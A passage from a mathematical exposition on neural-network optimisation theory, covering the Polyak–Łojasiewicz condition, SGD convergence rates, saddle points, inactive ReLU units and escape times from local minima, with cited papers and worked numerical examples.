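PL also bounds the distance to the nearest minimiser. Under PL, the Łojasiewicz argument shows that the gradient flow path from x has length at most √(2(F(x) − min F)/μ). The path ends at a point with zero gradient, which PL makes a minimiser, so the nearest minimiser is no further away than this. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, state the result as a growth condition, in which F(x) − min F is at least μ/2 times the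 squared distance to the nearest minimiser. An appendix by Karimi and colleagues mistakenly has 2μ instead of μ/2, which fails for F(x) = x²/2, where μ = 1. Combining the growth condition with the bound on F(x) − min F gives the same distance bound as before, ‖∇F(x)‖/μ, but now to the nearest of possibly many minimisers.

The argument also proves that a minimiser exists. The logistic loss on separable data has no minimiser, so it must violate PL. Far out along a separating direction, its slope is almost equal to its value, so the squared slope is much smaller than any fixed multiple of the value.

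A function can satisfy PL without being convex. The example of Karimi and colleagues is

F(x) = x² + 3 sin²x,

with μ = 1/32. Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, varies between −4 and 8, so F curves downwards in places, but its slope 2x + 3 sin 2x is zero only at x = 0. If the slope is 10⁻⁶, the bound puts x within 0.000032 of the minimiser. The true distance is about 0.00000013, because F is much more curved near zero than the constant 1/32 suggests.

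For a smooth function, no condition weaker than the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality bounds the distance to a minimiser in proportion to the gradient norm. Suppose that F is L-smooth and that every x lies within ‖∇F(x)‖/μ of a minimiser. By smoothness, F(x) − min F is at most L/2 times the squared distance, and therefore at most L‖∇F(x)‖²/(2μ²), which is the PL inequality with constant μ²/L. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2023) proves that the local versions of the distance bound and the PL inequality are equivalent near a local minimiser of any twice continuously differentiable function. Where only a Łojasiewicz inequality with a larger exponent holds, the distance shrinks more slowly than the gradient. For example, on x⁴/4, reducing the gradient by a factor of 1,000 reduces the distance by a factor of only 10.

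### How much PL assumes

Setting the gradient to zero in the PL inequality shows that every stationary point is a global minimiser, which excludes saddles and poor local minima. Changing the coefficient in the example from 3 to 5 is enough to break this, because x² + 5 sin²x has a local minimum near x = 2.45, where its value is about 8.

Even this property of stationary points is weaker than PL. Boumal and colleagues mention the function

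F(x, y) = (x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)²,

whose only stationary points are its two global minimisers, (−1, 0) and (1, 2). Along the curve y = (1 + x)/x² the first bracket is zero, and the gradient norm is 4|x(x² − 1)|. At x = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ the norm is 10⁻⁶, while F is almost 1 and y is about 1.6 × 10¹³. So a proof that a loss has no bad stationary points does not by itself show that points with small gradients are good.

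The main theorem of Boumal and colleagues shows that PL is restrictive. If a function on Euclidean space has derivatives of every order and satisfies PL everywhere, it equals its minimum plus a sum of squares, ‖φ(x)‖², where φ is a smooth map whose derivative has full rank at every point. The set of minimisers is connected and has no holes, so it cannot be a ring. If it is bounded, it is a single point.

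The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)²/2 also fails. Its minimisers form a hyperbola with two separate branches, and its gradient vanishes at the origin, where the loss is 1/2. But its gradient has a simple form:

‖∇F‖² = (a² + b²)(ab − 1)² = 2(a² + b²)F.

The PL inequality holds with constant μ in any region where a² + b² is at least μ. Proofs for larger networks use the same idea.

### Where wide networks satisfy it

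Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, study the squared loss F(w) = ½‖r‖², where the vector r lists the network's errors on its n training examples. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the parameters. Then ∇F = Jᵀr, so

‖∇F‖² = rᵀJJᵀr ≥ λ‖r‖² = 2λF,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix JJᵀ, called the tangent kernel. For the two-weight network with its single example, this matrix is the number a² + b². If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above μ in some region, the loss satisfies the inequality there with constant μ and minimum value zero.

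A network with fewer parameters than training examples cannot meet this condition, because JJᵀ then has rank below n and λ is zero everywhere. With more parameters than examples, counting dimensions suggests that λ is positive at most points. Liu and colleagues accordingly argue that the inequality holds on "most (but not all)" of the parameter space. Their theorem covers only a ball around a random starting point. It says that, with high probability, PL holds within distance R of the initial weights if the kernel is positive definite at the start and the width of the hidden layers is at least of order

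n R^(6H+2)/(λ₀ − μ)²,

up to logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of hidden layers, λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue at the start, and the output layer is linear. The reason is that wide networks are almost linear in their parameters within any fixed ball. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) relies on the same local result and notes that the loss need not satisfy PL globally.

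With three hidden layers, the sufficient width grows as R²⁰, so doubling the radius R multiplies it by about a million. The ball must be large enough to contain the whole training run. For SGD, the radius that Liu and colleagues need is proportional to 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Lowering δ from 10 to 1 per cent makes the radius ten times larger and the sufficient width 10²⁰ times larger. Narrower networks may also satisfy PL, but this theorem does not prove it.

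If the output passes through a nonlinear activation, the activation's slope must stay above some ρ > 0, and the PL constant shrinks by a factor of ρ². The saturated sigmoid unit has a slope of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which makes the constant about 1.2 × 10⁻¹². With this constant, a gradient of 10⁻⁶ is compatible with a gap of 0.405, as in the table.

Results for narrower networks are mixed. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that, for shallow ReLU networks with slightly more neurons than the target they must reproduce, PL fails even in small neighbourhoods of differentiable global minima. In *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024) object that verifying PL for deep networks takes a large, often impractical number of extra parameters. They propose a broader class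 of functions that allows saddles.

In *From Sublinear to Linear*, Aich, Aich and Wade (2025) derive a PL inequality for networks of finite width in a region around the starting point. Their constant is λ₀ minus the most that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue can fall within the region. Assuming that gradient descent stays in the region, they prove that it converges exponentially. In experiments on a two-class version of MNIST, the ratio of the squared gradient to the gap stayed positive, but a network of width 1,024 left the region at a step size of 0.001. Halving the step size reduced the distance it moved from 1.870 to 0.158 and restored the predicted behaviour.

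These measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because Aich and colleagues use the training loss at the end of each run in place of the minimum. The ratio would therefore stay positive even in a run that levelled off far above the true minimum. When the minimum of a squared loss is known to be zero, the loss is a better guide to the gap than any bound based on the gradient.

### What PL gives for SGD

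For SGD under PL and smoothness, Karimi and colleagues assume that the gradient estimates have a mean square of at most C². With a constant step size η below 1/(2μ), they prove

E[F(x_t) − min F] ≤ (1 − 2μη)^t (F(x_0) − min F) + LC²η/(4μ).

Only the first term shrinks as the run goes on. With suitable step sizes that shrink like 1/(μt), the bound becomes LC²/(2μ²t).

The value of this bound depends on μ. If L = C = 1, smoothness guarantees a root-mean-square gradient of 0.01 once the expected gap is 0.00005, which takes 10,000/μ² steps. If μ is 0.1, that is a million steps, compared with the 200 million that guarantee the same average gradient without PL when the initial gap is 1. If μ is 0.001, it is ten billion. PL still guarantees a small gap in F at the last iterate, which the general theorem never does, but when μ is below about 0.007 it no longer guarantees a small gradient in fewer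 steps.

Recent work extends these rates to other kinds of noise and other methods. Węgrzyn considers step sizes proportional to t^(−p), with p between 1/2 and 1, and noise whose standard deviation scales like t^s. Under PL and smoothness, the gap almost surely falls faster than t^(−r) for every r below 2p − 1 − 2s, provided that 2p − 1 − 2s is positive and s > p − 1. With p = 0.9, r can be anything below 0.8 if the noise has constant size, and anything below 0.6 if it grows like t^0.1. By the growth condition, the distance to the nearest minimiser then falls with at least half the exponent, which is just below 0.4 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

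*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) uses a version of PL that sums the layers' squared gradient norms, with a separate norm for each layer. It covers Gluon, which chooses a separate step size for each layer. The smoothness condition is weaker than usual because it lets the curvature grow with the gradient. With exact gradients and small ε, on the order of 1/(με) steps are enough to bring the smallest gap reached during the run below ε.

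All of these rates assume that PL holds at every point the run visits. For wide networks, Liu and colleagues prove that SGD stays in the ball with probability at least 1 − δ and converges exponentially, because the noise vanishes at a perfect fit.

### The same network with a different gradient

A gradient norm also depends on the units of the parameters. If u = 1,000x, the slope of F with respect to u is a thousandth of its slope with respect to x, although the model and its loss are the same. The PL constant shrinks by a factor of a million, so the bound on the gap does not change. The bound on the distance grows a thousandfold, just as distances do when measured in u.

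A network often has many parameter settings that compute the same function but have different gradients. The two-weight network multiplies its input by 4 both when a = b = 2 and when a = 200 and b = 0.02. The loss is 4.5 at both settings, but the gradient norm is about 8.5 at the first and 600 at the second.

Normalisation layers make this dependence especially simple. Batch normalisation subtracts from a unit's input its mean over the current batch of examples and divides the result by its standard deviation. Multiplying the incoming weights by c > 0 multiplies both the centred input and the standard deviation by c, so the factor cancels. If w stands for these weights, then

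F(cw) = F(w) for every c > 0.

Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives c∇F(cw) = ∇F(w), or

∇F(cw) = ∇F(w)/c.

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, points out this scaling for several kinds of normalisation, and *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) states it for scale-invariant functions in general. Multiplying the weights by a million makes the gradient a million times smaller, yet the network gives the same output for every input.

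For example, let F be 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between a weight vector w in the plane and the positive horizontal axis. The gradient norm is |sin θ|/‖w‖. At an angle of 60 degrees, the loss is 0.5 and its minimum is 0. The gradient norm there is 0.87 if w has length 1 and 0.00000087 if w has length one million. As w grows at a fixed angle, the gradient tends to zero while the gap between the loss and its minimum stays the same, so a non-constant scale-invariant loss cannot satisfy PL everywhere. It is also not L-smooth near the origin, because the gradient grows without limit as the weights shrink.

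Differentiating F(cw) = F(w) with respect to c instead, and then setting c = 1, gives

w · ∇F(w) = 0.

The gradient is therefore orthogonal to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, a gradient step always makes them longer:

‖w_{t+1}‖² = ‖w_t‖² + η²‖g_t‖².

This also holds for SGD if the loss on each batch is scale-invariant, since g_t is then orthogonal to w_t too. Noise alone can therefore reduce the measured gradient. Suppose that the weights start at length 1, the step size is 0.1 and every gradient estimate has length 1/‖w_t‖. After a million steps the weights have length 11.9, and the gradient for any given direction of the weight vector is about a twelfth of what it was at the start.

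Van Laarhoven shows that a step of size η changes the direction of w as much as a step of size η/‖w‖² would if w had length 1. In the example, this effective step size falls by a factor of 141. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) notes that multiplying the initial weights by C has the same effect as dividing their learning rate by C². The growth of ‖w‖ need not prevent convergence. In *Optimization Theory for ReLU Neural Networks Trained with Normalization Layers* (2020), Dukler, Gu and Montúfar prove that gradient descent reaches a global minimum for sufficiently wide two-layer networks with weight normalisation. Their proof again bounds the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel.

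Weight decay stops the weights from growing, but the penalised objective has no minimiser, because shrinking the weights always lowers the penalty without changing the scale-invariant loss. Its gradient is ∇F(w) + λw. The two terms are orthogonal, so the gradient's norm is at least λ‖w‖ and is never zero for nonzero weights. The earlier proof that weight decay creates a minimiser does not apply here, because it required a continuous loss and a non-constant scale-invariant loss is discontinuous at the origin.

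In practice, gradient steps lengthen the weights about as fast as weight decay shrinks them. In a simple model of SGD, van Laarhoven finds that the weights settle at a length of order (η/λ)^(1/4). Multiplying the weight decay by sixteen halves this length, which doubles the gradient for weights pointing in the same direction. In experiments with a batch-normalised network on CIFAR-10 images, the weight norms roughly followed this formula where training had time to converge. The best step size was inversely proportional to λ, which keeps the effective step size constant.

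For scale-invariant weights, the product ‖w‖·‖∇F(w)‖ is a better measure than the gradient norm because it does not change when the weights are rescaled. It equals the gradient norm at w/‖w‖, which is |sin θ| in the example. In a real network, one would have to compute it separately for each normalised group of weights. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) finds that weight decay shrinks the scale-invariant layers of a small network much more than its output layer, so a single gradient norm for the whole network mixes layers that have been rescaled by different amounts. The invariance is also only approximate. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) lists biases, weight decay, residual connections and the unnormalised last layer among the things that break it.

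## Is the point that training approaches a minimum?

The function F(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 has minimisers at (0, 1) and (0, −1), where F is −1/4, and a saddle at the origin, where F is 0. Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 10⁻⁶), with a step size of 0.1 and no noise. While y is small, each step multiplies it by about 1.1 and the gradient norm is about equal to y, so the norm stays below 0.01 for about 97 steps. Over the next 70 steps or so, the norm rises to 0.38 and falls back below 0.01, this time close to the minimiser at y = 1. At step 90, the gradient norm is about 0.005 and the parameters barely move, but F is still about 1/4 above its minimum.

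Starting ten times closer to the saddle delays escape by only 24 steps. But a run that starts with y exactly zero stays on the line y = 0 and converges to the saddle.

The gradient is zero at both the saddle and the minimisers, but the curvature differs. The Hessian matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues 1 and −1 at the saddle, and 1 and 2 at each minimiser. A strict saddle is a stationary point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so that F curves downwards in some direction. The definition usually includes maxima with a negative eigenvalue. A second-order stationary point is one where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

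### How noise helps SGD leave a strict saddle

Lee and colleagues proved that, even without noise, gradient descent with a step size below 1/L converges to strict saddles only from a set of starting points of measure zero, such as the line y = 0 in the example. A random starting point almost surely avoids this set.

Noise removes the dependence on the starting point. If the noise in the y-component has variance 1, then after ten steps from exactly y = 0, y has a standard deviation of about 0.5, ignoring the small y⁴ term. The saddle amplifies the noise because each random displacement grows by 10 per cent at every later step.

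Mertikopoulos and colleagues review the theorems on when SGD avoids saddles. Pemantle, and later Brandière and Duflo, proved that SGD with shrinking steps avoids a saddle with probability one if the Hessian there is invertible. Networks rarely satisfy this condition, because their saddles tend to have flat directions. Ge and colleagues allow a constant step size η but assume that every point satisfies one of three conditions: the gradient norm is at least ε, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −β or less, or a local minimiser lies within δ and F is strongly convex around it. The noise must be bounded and include a component drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. After enough steps, SGD is then close to a local minimiser with probability at least 1 − ζ. A smaller ζ requires a smaller η, so ζ cannot go to zero while η is fixed.

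Mertikopoulos and colleagues combine the advantages of both results. They take steps proportional to t^(−p), with 0 < p ≤ 1, and consider whole connected surfaces of strict saddles on which the nonzero eigenvalues stay away from zero. SGD converges to such a surface with probability zero from any starting point. Besides the boundedness conditions on F that they use to keep the iterates bounded, they require the noise Z to be bounded and to push in every direction. For some c > 0, at every point and for every unit vector u,

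E[max(Z·u, 0)] ≥ c.

This condition fails for most large networks. With n training examples, the gradient noise at any point lies in a space of at most n − 1 dimensions, because it consists of the differences between n gradients and their average. If the network has n or more parameters, some direction has no noise. SGD can still escape a saddle if there is some noise in a direction that leads away from it, or if training starts from a random point, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

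### Saddles without downward curvature

A second-order stationary point can still fail to be a minimum. The function F(y) = y³/3 + y⁴/4 has its minimum of −1/12 at y = −1. Its first and second derivatives are also both zero at y = 0, but F is lower just to the left of that point and higher just to the right. Gradient descent from y = 1 with a step size of 0.1 approaches zero from the right and never crosses it. After 1,000 steps, y is about 0.01 and the gradient is about 0.0001. Gradient flow leads to zero from every positive starting point, so starting at random does not rule this out.

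*Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2026) identifies a class of non-strict saddles that gradient flow avoids. The first non-zero term after the constant in F's Taylor expansion around the saddle is a polynomial P whose terms all have the same degree k. At a small distance r from the saddle in the direction of a unit vector v, F differs from its value at the saddle by about r^k P(v). The flow changes r and also turns v in the direction that lowers P on the unit sphere. It can approach the saddle only while P(v) is not negative. So if P has no local minimum on the sphere with a value of zero or more, almost every path turns towards a direction where P is negative and then moves away from the saddle.

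The formal condition is slightly stronger. The stationary points of P on the sphere must be isolated, and P must curve downwards in some direction at each one where P ≥ 0. The starting points from which gradient flow converges to the saddle then have measure zero. For y³/3, the "sphere" consists of the two points −1 and 1. At 1, P is positive and there is no direction in which to turn, so the condition fails, as it should, because gradient flow converges to 0 from every y > 0.

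A network that multiplies its input by three weights a, b and c in turn, with loss (abc − 1)²/2, satisfies the condition at the origin, where the Hessian is zero and P is −abc. Achour and colleagues show that many saddles of deeper linear networks satisfy the condition's requirement on curvature, but not always its requirement about isolated points. They conjecture that the second requirement is unnecessary. Their theorems are also about exact gradient flow, not SGD.

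Gradient descent can avoid a saddle in the limit and still take a long time to leave it. If all three weights start at 0.001, it takes about 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.1 to leave the area near the origin. If they start at 10⁻⁶, it takes about 10,000,000, because the number of steps is inversely proportional to the starting distance from the origin. At a strict saddle, the number of steps grows only logarithmically as that distance shrinks.

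Noise makes SGD leave sooner, but SGD still stays longer near flatter points. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues, 2025) studies functions of one variable with noise of constant size. If the first K derivatives of F are zero at a point and the next one is not, SGD started close enough to that point stays within about η^(1/(K+1)) of it for about η^(−2K/(K+1)) steps, up to logarithmic and similar slowly varying factors. With a step size η of 0.001, that is about 1,000 steps at the maximum of −y²/2, where K is 1, and about 32,000 at the maximum of −y⁴/4, where K is 3. Throughout those 32,000 steps, the gradient is at most about 0.006.

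One might hope to check at the end of training whether the point is a local minimum. For second-order stationary points this can be extremely hard. Take a graph, give each node i a variable y_i, choose a whole number k, and let

p(y) = (1 − 1/k)(Σ y_i²)² − 2 Σ y_i² y_j²,

where the second sum runs over the pairs of nodes joined by an edge. The gradient and Hessian of p are both zero at y = 0. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, p takes negative values exactly when the graph contains more than k nodes that are all joined to one another, called a clique. Because p scales with the fourth power of the distance from zero, it then takes negative values arbitrarily close to zero. So zero is a local minimiser exactly when the graph has no clique of more than k nodes.

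With k = 2 and a triangle, p(s, s, s) = −1.5s⁴, so zero is not a minimum. If we remove the edge between the first and third nodes, p becomes (y₁² + y₃² − y₂²)²/2, which is never negative, so zero is a minimum. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size is NP-complete. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary stationary point is a local minimum.

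### Noise that traps SGD at a maximum

The saddle theorems assume that the noise persists at the stationary point. If the noise vanishes there, SGD can converge even to a maximum. Suppose the loss on an example z is zx²/2, where z is −1.2 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average of z is −0.15, so the expected loss is −0.075x², which has its maximum at zero. An SGD step with step size 1 multiplies x by 1 − z, which is either 2.2 or 0.1.

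The mean of the two factors is 1.15, so the expected value of x grows by 15 per cent per step. Yet almost every run tends to zero. In a long run, about half the steps multiply x by 2.2 and half by 0.1, so each pair of steps typically multiplies it by 0.22. After 100 steps, x has shrunk by a factor of about 10³³ in a typical run, while its mean has grown by a factor of 1.2 million. This growth comes from extremely rare runs, since only about one in 3.5 million ends up further from zero than it started.

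Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* that, for losses of this form, SGD converges to zero in probability if the average of ln|1 − ηz| is negative. In the example with η = 1, the average is −0.76. They find the same behaviour in simulations with an added term x⁴/4, which stops the loss from falling without limit.

In this example, the gradient noise is proportional to x. It therefore violates Ge and colleagues' requirement that the noise have a fixed bound. It also violates Mertikopoulos and colleagues' requirement that the noise push in every direction, because it is zero at x = 0.

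In the example, SGD converges to the maximum for step sizes between about 0.28 and 1.5, and moves away from it for smaller ones. SGD therefore escapes eventually if the step size shrinks to zero, but this may take many steps. Undoing the contraction from 100 steps of size 1 would take about 8,000 steps of size 0.1.

Ziyin and colleagues also show that no step size up to 1 guarantees a fast escape. If z is 1 or −1.1 with equal probability, the best step size is about 0.045, and a typical run still needs about 2,000 steps to increase x tenfold. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the same increase takes about 47 steps. Moving the average of z closer to zero can make the escape arbitrarily slow.

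Stochastic training can converge to a saddle even in a small network. At the origin of the two-weight network, the gradient is zero for every example, so the noise vanishes. If the target is 1.2 or −0.9 with equal probability, its mean is 0.15 and the origin is a strict saddle of the expected loss. Near the origin, a step of size 1 multiplies a + b by 2.2 or 0.1, and a − b by −0.2 or 1.9. Over many steps, both quantities typically shrink, so a run that starts close enough to the origin will probably converge to the saddle. This requires a large step size and target noise that is large relative to the mean target, so it is a worst case and doesn't describe normal training.

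### Inactive ReLU units

Escaping every saddle and maximum would still not guarantee a global minimum, because a run can end at a local one. In ReLU networks, such minima are easy to construct. Suppose that a network has to learn x² for inputs drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, with the expected squared error as its loss. Its output is

c + v₁ max(w₁x + b₁, 0) + … + v_h max(w_h x + b_h, 0).

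If b₁ and w₁ + b₁ are both negative, the first unit outputs zero for every input. The gradients with respect to w₁, b₁ and v₁ are then zero on every example, so SGD never changes these parameters and the unit stays inactive.

If all the units are inactive, only c can change. The best value is c = 1/3, the average of x², which gives a loss of 4/45 ≈ 0.089. This is a local minimum, because small changes to the other parameters leave the units inactive. With a single active unit, the network could represent 1/27 + (4/3)max(x − 1/3, 0), which has a loss of only 0.0011.

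If the weights and biases are initialised as independent normal variables with the same variance, each unit has a 3/8 chance of starting inactive. In a network with ten units, the chance that all start inactive is only about 0.006 per cent, but there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one does.

Jentzen and Riekert (2024) show in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* that one inactive unit is enough to keep training from reaching the global minimum. A network with h units, one of them inactive, computes a function that a network with h − 1 units could also compute. Its loss therefore never gets below the best value for h − 1 units. If the smaller network has a minimiser with positive loss, adding a unit can lower the loss, so that value is above the best value for h units. If each unit is inactive at the start with probability q, independently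 of the others, the probability that the loss gets arbitrarily close to its infimum is at most e^(−qh).

Their main theorem applies in the following setting:

- The network has one hidden layer of h ReLU units, and the loss is the expected squared error.
- The inputs have a continuous density that is positive inside a cube and zero outside it, and the average target is a continuous function of the input.
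- The first-layer weights and biases start as independent variables with the same distribution, which may be rescaled with h and has positive density around zero.
- No setting of the parameters reproduces the average target exactly.

Under these conditions, the probability that SGD misses the infimum of the loss tends to one as h grows. This holds for any step sizes and batch sizes. It also holds for momentum, AdaGrad, RMSprop and Adam, because none of these methods moves a parameter whose gradient has always been zero.

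The width needed for this to matter depends strongly on the number of inputs. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, and weights and biases drawn from the same normal distribution, a unit is inactive with probability below 1 in 70,000. For 1,000 units, the theorem then allows up to a 98 or 99 per cent chance of reaching the infimum. If all biases start at zero and the cube contains the origin, that probability of inactivity is zero and the bound gives no information.

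Missing the global minimum may also raise the loss very little. In the example with target x², a network with m active units can reach a loss of 1/(180(m + ½)⁴). With 100 units this is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If 38 of them are inactive, the remaining 62 can still reach 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Jentzen and Riekert state that their theorem does not rule out good local minima.

Bad local minima also provably exist. In the setting above, a network with h units has at least h + 1 local minima with different losses. Each consists of the best network with 0, 1, 2 or more units, plus enough inactive units to bring the total to h. For the target x², the highest of these losses is 0.089, and the next three are at most 0.0011, 0.00014 and 0.00004.

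Two further papers extend the result to deep networks. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) covers ReLU networks of any depth and the loss on a finite training set. It shows that the probability of missing the global minimum tends to one as the number of parameters grows, provided that the first hidden layer is not too narrow compared with the others. The result also assumes that the network almost certainly cannot fit the training data exactly. A large enough ReLU network can fit any fixed training set with distinct inputs, so this assumption requires the training set to grow with the network.

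*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) treats the loss on the whole data distribution instead. It shows that if the average target depends on the input, training misses the infimum with positive probability for any fully connected network with at least one hidden layer and an activation that is constant on some interval. The probability approaches one only for very deep networks. If every unit in one layer is inactive, the network's output no longer depends on its input, and a deep network has many layers in which this can happen.

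A rough calculation shows how deep such a network might have to be. After the first hidden layer, a ReLU unit receives only non-negative inputs, so it is inactive if its bias and all its incoming weights are negative. In a layer of width 2, this happens to both units with probability 1/64, and among 100 such layers it happens at least once with probability 79 per cent. In a layer of width 10, the probability that it happens to every unit is 2⁻¹¹⁰, so the network would need around 10³³ layers for this to be likely.

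Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, give evidence that training typically ends at a good point that is not optimal. They prove this for gradient flow on networks with one input and one hidden layer, with a special random initialisation and only the biases trained. The loss falls to a level that tends to zero as the width grows, with a probability that tends to one. In their simulations of SGD and Adam, which trained all the parameters of networks with up to three hidden layers, runs also tended to end near such points.

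### Networks that can fit every example

If a network can fit all of its training examples with units to spare, an inactive unit does not raise the best achievable training loss, which is zero with h units and also with h − 1. Jentzen and Riekert's argument therefore does not apply. Other theorems prove that SGD does reach a global minimum in this setting. For very wide networks, the proof relies on the PL condition in a ball around the starting point.

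An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent under a Local Łojasiewicz Condition*, cover some networks of moderate width. Their main condition, due to Chatterjee, concerns a ball of radius r around the starting point x_0. Let α be the smallest value of ‖∇F(x)‖²/F(x) in the ball, leaving out points where F is zero. The condition is

4F(x_0) < r²α.

The Łojasiewicz length argument shows that the gradient flow path from x_0 has length at most 2√(F(x_0)/α). The condition makes this bound less than r, so the path stays inside the ball and ends at a point of zero loss.

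For SGD, An and Lu further assume that the noise variance is at most proportional to F, and that F stays above some positive level near the edge of the ball. If the constant step size is small enough and the initial loss is below a threshold that depends on δ, SGD then converges to a point of zero loss with probability at least 1 − δ.

The condition on the starting point is restrictive, even for the two-weight network with target 1. It holds at a = 1, b = 0.9, where the loss is 0.005, but fails for every r at a = b = 0.5, where the loss is 0.28. Gradient descent with small steps reaches a minimiser from both points, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For larger networks, the known cases that satisfy it have at least as many input dimensions as training examples.

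An and Lu also construct bounded noise that almost surely drives the iterates out of the ball. But this noise always points in the same direction, so it cannot average to zero and the gradient estimate is biased. The construction leaves open whether bounded, unbiased noise could have the same effect.

Widening a ReLU network never removes the bad local minimum where all units are inactive, which has a positive loss unless all the targets are equal. Extra width does make training less likely to start there. In the one-input example, the probability is (3/8)^h, which quickly becomes negligible as the width h grows.

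### How long it takes to reach a global minimum

SGD with a constant step size can leave a local minimum if the noise happens to push it uphill for long enough. In principle, it then finds the global minimum eventually. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, estimate how long this takes. For small η, the expected number of steps until SGD comes close to a global minimiser is about

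e^(E/η),

where E depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point. They prove upper and lower bounds of this form, which agree in the exponent up to an arbitrarily small error.

If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate, climbing from a local minimum over a barrier of height B adds 2B/σ² to the exponent. With σ = 1 and a single barrier of height 0.25, the height in the example at the start of this section, the estimate is e^(0.5/η). The table compares this estimate with √η, the smallest root-mean-square gradient that the average-gradient bound can guarantee when L = σ = 1.

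| Step size η | Limit of the gradient bound, √η | Estimated steps to cross the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.005 | 0.07 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

Smaller steps give a smaller gradient but make it much harder to leave a bad minimum. Halving the step size squares the estimated time needed to leave. When L = Δ = σ = 1, taking 80,000 steps of size 0.005 guarantees a root-mean-square gradient of 0.1, but that is far too few steps to cross the barrier.

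When a function has several local minima, the average time to reach the global one can depend on a barrier that is not on the direct route. Azizian and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two variables that has three minima in a row, with the global one at one end. A run that starts near the middle minimum may go straight to the global one, or it may first fall into the minimum at the far end, which is deeper than the middle one and takes much longer to escape. These detours are common enough to dominate the average time, so its exponent depends on the climb out of the far minimum. In simulations with 500 runs for each step size η, the logarithm of the average time grew linearly with 1/η, at close to the predicted rate.

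If every local minimum of F is global, E is zero and the time grows more slowly than any exponential in 1/η. If the non-global minima are shallow, E is small.

The estimate assumes that F and its gradient norm grow to infinity, that F is L-smooth, and that the noise has light tails and positive variance in every direction. The variance condition fails for networks with at least as many parameters as training examples, for the reason given above in the discussion of saddles. Azizian and colleagues leave the case where the noise vanishes at a perfect fit to future work.

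The estimate in the table also depends on the noise having light tails. Dudukalov and colleagues consider noise of infinite variance, for which the probability of a shock larger than u falls roughly like u^(−α), with α between 1 and 2. A single large shock can then carry the parameter over a barrier of any height, and SGD starts to move between minima after about η^(−α) steps. With α = 1.5 and η = 0.01, this takes on the order of 1,000 steps, compared with 10²¹ in the table.

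For noise of finite variance, they also identify a range of run lengths in which the starting point determines which minimum the run ends near. If the number of steps is much larger than 1/η but much smaller than 1/η², where η is the step size, a run in one variable that does not start too close to a maximum ends near the minimum of the basin where it started. For a step size of 0.001, the run must be much longer than 1,000 steps and much shorter than a million.

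Escape soon becomes very unlikely as the steps shrink. Under the schedule η_t = 1/t, the estimated escape time for the barrier of height 0.25 is e^(t/2), which already exceeds 10²¹ at step 100. Schedules that drive the gradient to zero therefore tend to fix the basin early in the run.

No other method can be fast on every function either, unless P = NP. Adding ‖y‖⁶ to the polynomial p built from a graph gives a function that has a minimiser. Its minimum is negative if the graph has a clique of more than k nodes, and zero otherwise. An algorithm that always found the minimum value in polynomial time would therefore solve the clique problem in polynomial time. An approximate value would be enough, because a negative minimum is below zero by at least 4/(27k³(k + 1)³), which shrinks only polynomially as the graph grows.

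## What does a gradient norm mean for a loss with kinks?

The bound on the average gradient norm assumes that F is L-smooth, but the loss of a ReLU network usually is not. For example, the slope of F(x) = |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so no constant L limits how fast the gradient changes. The minimiser is x = 0, but the gradient norm is still 1 at x = 10⁻⁹.

If gradient descent starts between −1 and 1 and takes steps of size 1/t, it is within a millionth of the minimiser at zero after a million steps. But unless an iterate lands exactly on zero, all million gradients have norm 1, so their average norm is also 1. This is the reverse of the failures described so far, because the iterates converge but the gradients do not shrink. A rule that stops training once the gradient norm falls below 0.01 would never stop this run.

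The same thing happens in a ReLU network with a single weight w and output max(wx, 0). Suppose its two training examples have inputs 1 and −1, both with target −1. The average of half the squared errors is ((1 + |w|)² + 1)/4, which is smallest at w = 0. At every other w the gradient norm is (1 + |w|)/2, so it never falls below 1/2.

### Three substitutes for the gradient

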